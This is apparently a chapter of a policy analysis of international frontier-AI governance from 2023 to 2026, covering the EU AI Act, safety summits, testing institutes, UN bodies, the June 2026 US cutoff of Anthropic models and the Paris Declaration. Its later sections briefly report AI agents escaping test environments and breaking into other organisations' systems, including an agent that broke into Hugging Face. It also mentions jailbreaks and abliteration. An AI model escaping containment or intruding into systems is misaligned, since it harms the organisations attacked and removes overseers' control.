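The clearest evidence that European rules can change an AI product everywhere comes from the older privacy law. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. On 25 April OpenAI let users worldwide keep their conversations out of training, and three days later it restored the service in Italy. The timing suggests that the Italian order at least sped up the feature's release, though OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

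The AI Act's effect is harder to isolate. Every leading American developer except Meta has signed at least the safety chapter of the code, and so has accepted that a foreign regulator may check its safety work. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the code came out. The code mostly committed them to what they already said they did, as a realist would predict. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents, so a company that improves its reporting now may be responding to an American law. The EU has added a regulator that can demand the evidence behind a company's promises and punish the company for withholding it.

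There is hardly any evidence that Chinese developers have changed their behavior in response to these rules. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then blocked DeepSeek's chatbot. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and a regulator can do little about copies that people already have.

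Some American companies have kept products out of Europe instead of changing them. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that could handle images in the EU, and blamed "unpredictable" regulation. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones there until 2025, and OpenAI's video generator, Sora, arrived more than two months late. The companies mainly blamed privacy and competition law, so these delays are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects. But they show that a developer can treat Europe separately by delaying releases there, so Bradford's fifth condition holds less strongly. Most of the products eventually arrived, though, so the companies still wanted the market.

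Lobbying, much of it from Europe, weakened the law before and after it passed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The US government also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

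The Commission proposed the Omnibus less than three months after that threat, so American pressure may well have contributed to it. But if Washington wanted to free its frontier developers from the rules, it achieved little, because the duties on their models survived and enforcement began on the planned date. The Brussels effect also depends on companies being free to stay in the European market. When the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models in June 2026, Europeans lost access, and no European rule could have prevented it.

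### Twenty jurisdictions and one close relative

Bradford describes a second way for EU rules to spread, in which other governments copy them into their own law. The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues is the best available evidence on whether this has happened for general-purpose AI. Five researchers searched the official texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills from the EU and nineteen countries and territories. They looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

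A study of twenty jurisdictions found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 85, or 22 per cent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Most of the rules apply to whoever uses or sells an AI product, and very few apply to the company that trained the model.

The gap is widest in the areas that matter most for frontier AI. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are in binding law. Among the jurisdictions studied, only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

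The study's four categories come partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well. The researchers recorded what documents require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although it has no legal force.

Even so, few governments have copied the EU's rules for general-purpose models, though several have borrowed its category of high-risk uses. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with binding duties on developers, but none had passed when the study ended in July. The current text of Chile's bill closely follows the AI Act, and two experts on Chile expected it to go no further in its present form. Switzerland has done almost nothing on the subject, and an expert reviewer thought this was because the AI Act would reach the same companies anyway.

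South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study besides the EU that puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, which the developer can contest | 10²⁶ operations, and the model must also be state of the art and pass a test of severity |
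| Binding duty to assess risks | Yes | Yes |
| Binding duty to report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, less than €20,000 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would normally fall under the EU's heavier duties but not South Korea's. The Korean duties cover companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and do not mention weapons or loss of control. The study's summary says that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings include a Korean article with the same requirement. Either way, South Korea's fine of less than €20,000 would not influence a company with billions in revenue. South Korea has focused mainly on building an AI industry, and a weaker law costs that industry less.

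### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, tried to set common rules by treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Neither China nor any African country took part in the negotiations.

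The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. Governments must also assess the risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether some uses call for a ban. Schwab and colleagues left the convention out of their count because it sets no computing threshold and no tests for general-purpose models.

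The convention's exemptions are broad. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although the government's other human rights obligations still hold, and the convention does not cover national defence. Otherwise, it fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures", which leaves it wide freedom. This was a compromise between the EU, which wanted companies covered, and the United States, which did not. Norway has chosen to apply the duties to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

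The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty states and the EU as signatories to the convention as of late October 2026. The United States signed on the first day, under the Biden administration, but has not ratified. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Fifteen members have signed. The EU gave up little by ratifying first, because it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

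## 2023 to August 2026: AI summits, safety institutes and the UN process

The EU can make demands of AI developers because they want access to its market. Most middle powers have no market of that size, so from 2023 they tried to gain influence through meetings and expertise instead. Britain, South Korea, France and India held summits, Japan led the G7 to a code of conduct, ten governments linked their testing institutes, and Spain and Costa Rica led the UN negotiations that created a scientific panel. None of this legally binds developers, but it could still shape a norm if companies kept their promises and came to treat doing so as ordinary practice.

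### Four summits and their promises

| Summit | Promise that mattered most | Who made it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Let governments test new models before release | Ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers | Partly |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models that are too dangerous | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Twelve published one |
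| Paris, February 2025 | $400 million to start a foundation for public-interest AI | France, other governments, charities and companies | The foundation is operating |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages | American and Indian developers | Too early to tell |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's diplomatic success was that both the United States and China signed. The agreement on testing was more useful, but China was not part of it. British and American government testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. But Google gave British testers Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, and sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety promises.

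The companies made their biggest promises at the Seoul summit. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated review by a group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

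Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened, so the summit prompted nine at most. It probably did prompt several of those, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Governments made less progress. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but they had none to announce in Paris.

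By then the series was changing direction. About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, later said that Vice President J.D. Vance had gone to Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In New Delhi a year later, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, along with China and more than eighty other governments. It could easily do so because the text was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

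### Japan's code and its reports

Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in 2023 and started the Hiroshima process on AI. That October the group published an eleven-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, covering areas such as testing, security and incident reports. The code is voluntary, and the G7 does not include China. But Japan got the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to collect companies' answers to a common questionnaire on how they apply the code. About twenty organisations had answered by spring 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Japanese firms.

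At a New Delhi panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most important safety infrastructure to build now. His view is not neutral, since the OECD runs the questionnaire through which companies report. Outsiders can compare the companies' answers side by side, but nobody checks whether the answers are true.

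### The institutes, and who lets them in

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the institutes formed a network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member.

The members have run several tests together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Australian Department of Industry 2025, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*). The testers gave two models prompts in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili, and found the safeguards somewhat weaker outside English. They also found that people sometimes disagreed with the grades another AI model gave the answers. A later exercise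 examined AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or assist fraud (Australian Department of Industry 2025, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*). In July 2026 the network published guidance on automated testing, in which a model often does the scoring.

The work resembles the joint tests that a Swedish-led group of seismologists ran before the nuclear test ban. A seismologist in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission, but an AI institute usually needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. The language test avoided this problem by using Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, which anyone could download. For the most capable models, the developer decides how early testers get access, for how long, and whether they may see a version without its safeguards. A developer that disliked the findings could give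 testers less access the next time.

The EU is the only member of the network that can demand access to models, a power its AI Office holds over those on the European market. Britain has more experienced testers but no such power. Even good access does not settle whether a model is safe. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that tests often fail to predict how models behave in real use. More than a hundred experts prepared that report, with support from over thirty countries and organisations.

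In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name suited the US government, which had already dropped the word from its own institute's name. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the institute, wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The network's best-practice document is about helping businesses and governments adopt AI (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science 2026). This aim is more modest than preventing catastrophe, but it has kept American experts involved in the network. Reliable tests are useful for both aims.

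### How Spain and Costa Rica got a UN panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on its governance, but left the details for later. That November, the president of the General Assembly asked ambassadors Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to lead the negotiations, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments began meeting in January 2025 and had gone through a first draft and four revisions by mid-July.

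Developing countries were unhappy for much of that time. In June the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, said it could not support the draft, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) by the rights organisation Global Partners Digital. The group wanted governments to stay in charge and poorer countries to get more help writing their own AI policies. Global Partners Digital itself wanted companies and civil society to have a larger role.

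The governments disagreed most about what the Dialogue would produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* traces how the provision on its output shrank.

| Text | What governments would work towards |
|---|---|
| Third revision, June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, July 2025 | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, August 2025 | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

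The facilitators hoped the fourth revision would be final. They put it under a silence procedure, in which a text is accepted unless a government objects by a deadline, and allowed less than a day for objections (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández 2025). At least one government presumably objected, because the text that the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August was weaker than the fourth revision.

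The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. They review existing research and write one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution does not give them the right to test a model or question a developer. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and its two chairs write their own summary, so governments do not have to agree on a text. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. The Assembly can reconsider both at its session beginning in September 2027.

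American opposition became clear after the text passed. In February 2026, when the Assembly was due to appoint the forty experts, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that it lost by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Ukraine abstained because it objected to Russia's nominee, and Tunisia also abstained. Inquirer, a Philippine news site, reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

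The vote shows that middle powers will defy the United States on AI when they have little to lose. Creating the panel took no capability away from any American company, and allies could vote for it without changing their laws.

### What Geneva produced

El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than sixty ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States largely stayed away. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) consider this absence too important to ignore because American policy influences so many smaller countries.

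The panel presented a preliminary report, which found AI governance spread across more than forty kinds of instrument, most of them voluntary. The chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation (UN ODET, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Developers could agree with all four points without changing their practices.

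Costa Rica made the most practical proposal, which was for countries to agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways to report incidents before the next Dialogue in May 2027. Kenya and Brazil could then tell, for example, if the same fault in an AI agent had caused trouble in both countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea and a wider plan to link existing initiatives, which it calls a "Dialogue of Dialogues", but accepts that the plan cannot bind the United States or China.

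### Safety for whom? The access objection

For many developing countries, the main danger is being left without AI or depending on someone else's. The Group of 77 (2026) told the Geneva meeting that its success would depend on whether more developing countries gained knowledge, computing infrastructure, money and technology. In an earlier statement, the group said that discussing oversight is meaningful only alongside efforts to close those gaps, including technology transfer on preferential terms. The South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

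Safety rules could make this worse. If governments stopped developers from publishing powerful models, a university in Nairobi would lose access to models it can download and run without permission. Expensive testing requirements favour companies that can pay for them, and nearly all of those are American or Chinese. Export controls justified on security grounds keep advanced chips out of some countries altogether. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic cut off its foreign users, which gave the objection a new example.

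Some of the conflict is avoidable. A requirement to test whether the few largest models could help with biological weapons would not restrict a clinic that uses AI to read X-rays. Downloadable models are a harder case. They are valuable to poorer countries because nobody can switch them off, but that also means nobody can recall a dangerous one.

The objection matters for building a coalition because the Group of 77 has more than two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. A safety coalition of rich middle powers could not win there without the support of many G77 members, and would probably have to offer them computing power or money in return. China already appeals to the same governments. Its ambassador in Geneva said that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative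 to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). That principle also suits China commercially, since Chinese companies make many of the best downloadable models.

The bloc is less united than its joint statements suggest. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk! 2026) points out that the Group's statement in Geneva, which Uruguay's delegation read out, never mentioned human rights, but that Uruguay's own statement did. Civil society networks from developing countries went further and asked for a worldwide halt to the sale and use of high-risk systems such as spyware, along with a shared public computing facility (Lean 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). Aneja and Gupta question whether more access to AI is always good for poorer countries. A coalition that offered both access and protection would therefore find some partners.

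### Did the promises harden?

The promise to publish a safety framework has gained the most force. In September 2023 hardly any developers had such a framework. Within two years most leading American developers did, and California and the EU had turned parts of the practice into law. Critics in the British parliament could accuse Google of breaking a promise because it had made one in writing at the Seoul summit. The promise had much less effect on Chinese signatories, at least when METR made its list.

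The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much weaker, because each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A voluntary promise cannot stop a company from making its restraint depend on its rivals in this way. When the Seoul commitments came out, Tech Monitor reported that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said they would need to be accompanied by regulation.

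Early testing by governments falls somewhere between the two. Several developers now take part regularly, but outside the EU they can mostly stop when they like. At the New Delhi panel, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them. Most of the governments at these summits have no such agency for frontier AI.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. Over the next few months, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By the General Assembly's September meeting, national leaders were asking for much more than voluntary frameworks.

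## June to December 2026: Leaders call for control of frontier AI

The leaders who met in New York in September were worried about AI agents that had escaped from tests. They also remembered how quickly the US government had cut off their access to two models in June. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone.

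### Eighteen days in June

Mythos and Fable have the same underlying abilities. Because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than human experts, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. It sold Fable, which has more safeguards, to the public. In early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The American order came shortly afterwards. British government testers had helped to check Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

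The government's letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak it reviewed amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but within a week more than a hundred American and allied security experts also called for an end to the restrictions.

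The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than a hundred American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

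Allied governments mostly took this as a warning about dependence. Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that other countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Macron told the G7 that the American reaction was in some ways "strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported. France's advisory council on AI was blunter, writing in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) that the "kill switch" Europeans had feared was now real, and that hosting American services in French data centres would not remove the risk.

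Building an alternative to American AI will take years. Some 46 countries were already publicly funding about 135 national AI projects, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. The German Marshall Fund argues that Europe cannot become fully independent and will probably put its security data on home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. At the G7 summit in Evian, Macron sought a quicker solution, giving allies access to Anthropic's models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)).

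The order is awkward for anyone who wants both safety and access. A government had stopped a frontier model within hours because of a security fear, and many safety campaigners want governments to have roughly that power. The allies complained that Washington had used it against foreigners without consulting them. Anthropic also objected more to the procedure than to the power, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. At a lunch in Evian, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a US-led international coalition with binding rules.

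### Three demands from Norway and Finland

In early September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded by telling reporters that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, the government would have stepped in. He was already in close contact with leaders abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

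On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a political declaration of about a page with three demands (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

| Who should act | What the leaders want | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Published safety procedures, mandatory testing before release, and outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks | Who makes the testing mandatory |
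| Governments and regional bodies | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Who pays, and who must report to whom |
| UN members | To "explore creating" an institution that sets standards, makes verification possible and calls states together when models cross capability thresholds | The thresholds, the institution's powers and any date |

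"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but the leaders addressed that demand to companies, which cannot impose rules on one another. The leaders' own governments could pass testing laws, but the Call does not commit them to do so. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump had already asked American developers to give the US government access to new models 30 days before release. The Call's signatories wanted qualified outsiders to have access too.

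Testing before release would also have done little to stop the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face that summer, because the agent escaped during a test. The third demand comes closer to addressing that problem, since an institution could in principle watch for dangerous abilities while a model is in development. But the institution would need agreed thresholds, which governments had promised in Seoul two years earlier to work on, and information that only the developers have.

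The leaders also tried to address the objection about access that developing countries had raised in Geneva. They said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries, and promised more regions a share in expertise and evaluation. They did not offer computing power or guaranteed access to models, which the Group of 77 would probably have valued more.

### Twenty countries and the missing powers

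The official list at launch has twenty countries and the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and the total includes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another government may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice. The text remained open for more leaders to endorse.

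The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The group extended beyond Europe, but only five of the twenty belong to the Group of 77 and none is in Latin America. None hosts a developer at the leading edge, so the demands on companies would fall mainly on other countries' industries. Three signatories, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, had left the landmine ban less than a year before, but signing the Call required no sacrifice from them comparable to staying in the ban.

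The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the call. South Korea and Brazil, which have worked on their own AI laws, did not either. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. The French advisory council's June note may help explain that absence. The council distrusted the renewed warnings about catastrophic AI risk, which it saw as a way for a few large companies to keep the best technology for themselves. Macron also had his own text within seven weeks.

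Experts in Norway called the appeal toothless. The AI professor Morten Goodwin said it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). The appeal does lack real power, but so did the Irish resolution of 1961 until the superpowers wanted a treaty like it.

In September 2026 there was little sign of that on the American side. Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme", in line with his technology adviser's remarks on global AI governance in New Delhi seven months earlier. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. Three of the Call's signatories, Denmark, Latvia and Bahrain, had temporary seats on the Council. But none of the five permanent members had signed, and any of them could have vetoed a binding resolution.

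### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. Participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Companies signed it alongside governments, so it includes promises from some AI developers, though how much they promised depends on the verbs used in the text.

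| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise, or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Setting up a common framework, and publishing "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format | The role that the network of testing institutes "can play" |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | The need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage |
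| Openness | Developers will disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks | They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build in ways to stop models they control, including during training and internal use | |
| Downloadable models | | The risk that users strip out the safeguards |
| Company governance | Developers will work on a clear structure with independent oversight | The importance of constant monitoring and of protecting internal researchers |
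| Incidents | Sharing information, reporting and early warning, in general terms | The value of classifying incidents alike and of "exploring whether" a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels, without retaliation | |

The toughest-sounding promise, "strict compliance", depends on national authorities to set standards and requires nothing where they have set none. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, whose government did not sign. In the EU, developers already have to obey the AI Act.

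The shutdown clause is the best part of the declaration. It covers training and internal use, which the Call's demand for testing before release did not. A developer that signed the declaration but had no way to stop an agent on its own computers would clearly have broken its commitment. But the text does not specify when a developer must shut a system down, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that others have downloaded.

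The Paris text is much weaker than the Call on outside evaluation. In September the leaders wanted mandatory tests and "sufficient access" for evaluators. In Paris the developers agreed only to support evaluation where it was appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with what they already did, so a company could sign without changing anything. The wording is probably softer because the developers who would have to open up their models were now signatories.

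The incident clause has a similar problem. Suppose a signatory's AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Oslo. The declaration does not settle whether the company would have to tell Norway, how soon, or whether Norway would have to warn Finland. The EU's code of practice does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The Paris signatories recognised the value of aligning such arrangements but left the details for later.

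Governments can keep the whistleblower promise without anyone's permission, and it could be useful because employees often see problems that outside testers miss. But many of the most relevant employees work in California. A French or Canadian official could listen to them in confidence, though the official could do little if their employer fired them.

France's influence is easiest to see in the clause on downloadable models. In it, developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but only alongside the benefits of publishing models openly. Mistral and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, were among the signatories.

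The declaration mentions verification only once, in a list of areas where participants saw an urgent need for results, and does not specify who would verify what. The mention is in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch copy, but was not in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

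The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that it sets no shared risk limits. If two developers found that their models gave the same amount of help to someone making a virus, one could hold its model back and the other could release it without either breaking its promises. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

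### Six signatories or nine

Early reports named six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine. The Canadian list names ten companies and the Dutch list nine, because only the Canadian list includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Dozens of countries also signed a separate French declaration that week on protecting children from AI (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)), so a longer list from Paris may show the signatories of that declaration.

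Only five of the twenty countries behind the September Call signed in Paris. Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa are missing from the Dutch list. Britain, France and Japan, which had stayed out in September, signed in November. The two texts had 24 signatories between them, a respectable number for a coalition, but these countries did not all agree to the same thing.

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Bessent attended, so a senior American official heard the discussion, but his presence did not commit Washington to anything. Google's absence is a serious gap because it is one of the three leading American developers and had joined the Seoul commitments. Its main AI laboratory is in London, but it did not sign even though Britain did. No Chinese developer signed either, so the companies that publish many of the strongest downloadable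 models made no promise about those models.

### Britain's G20 plan and Norway's programme

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. After the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

The G20's large advantage over the Paris group is that the United States and China both belong to it. India, Brazil, South Korea and South Africa are also members. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block a text. And because its statements are not legally binding, members can ignore them, as Russia did with the 2022 statement on nuclear threats. Britain could probably get a sentence about human control of AI into a G20 statement. Getting agreement on shared thresholds or a duty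 to admit inspectors would be much harder, and a British government that depends on American companies for early access to models may not want to push very hard.

Norway will next work through a smaller group, the Nordic and Baltic countries. It will chair their digital cooperation in 2027 and has made frontier AI safety its main focus, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers also adopted a statement about relying on too few digital suppliers, a worry that events in June had made more concrete. These governments have no leading developers to regulate, but they could agree on how to classify incidents and share reports among themselves without waiting for the G20.

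On 13 November, Norway set up a fast-working expert group to study what AI means for the country's basic security interests, as announced in the Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). It is a little odd that Støre called for an international institution two months before his own government began this study, but the study may give Norwegian diplomats a more specific proposal to make in 2027.

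### What Trump and Xi discussed without them

The two AI powers were meanwhile talking to each other. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

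Bessent went further and said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. It is weak evidence of a US commitment, because American delegates in Geneva that same month opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

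Some of this resembles what the smaller states had asked for, probably because the same incidents alarmed everyone. The Call's signatories wanted shared incident reports and human control of AI. Washington and Beijing set up an incident channel, and Xi's government used almost the same words about human control. But the Americans announced their dialogue at most nine days after the Call came out on 21 September, and governments rarely arrange such things that fast. The language of human control also predates the Call. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

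There is hardly any evidence that the smaller states influenced the American or Chinese government, and they took no part in the discussions between Trump and Xi. They had more success with American companies. In Paris, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed promises that their own government would not sign, including one to be able to shut down models during training. But those companies had their own reasons to want common rules, and the promises fitted much of what they already did.

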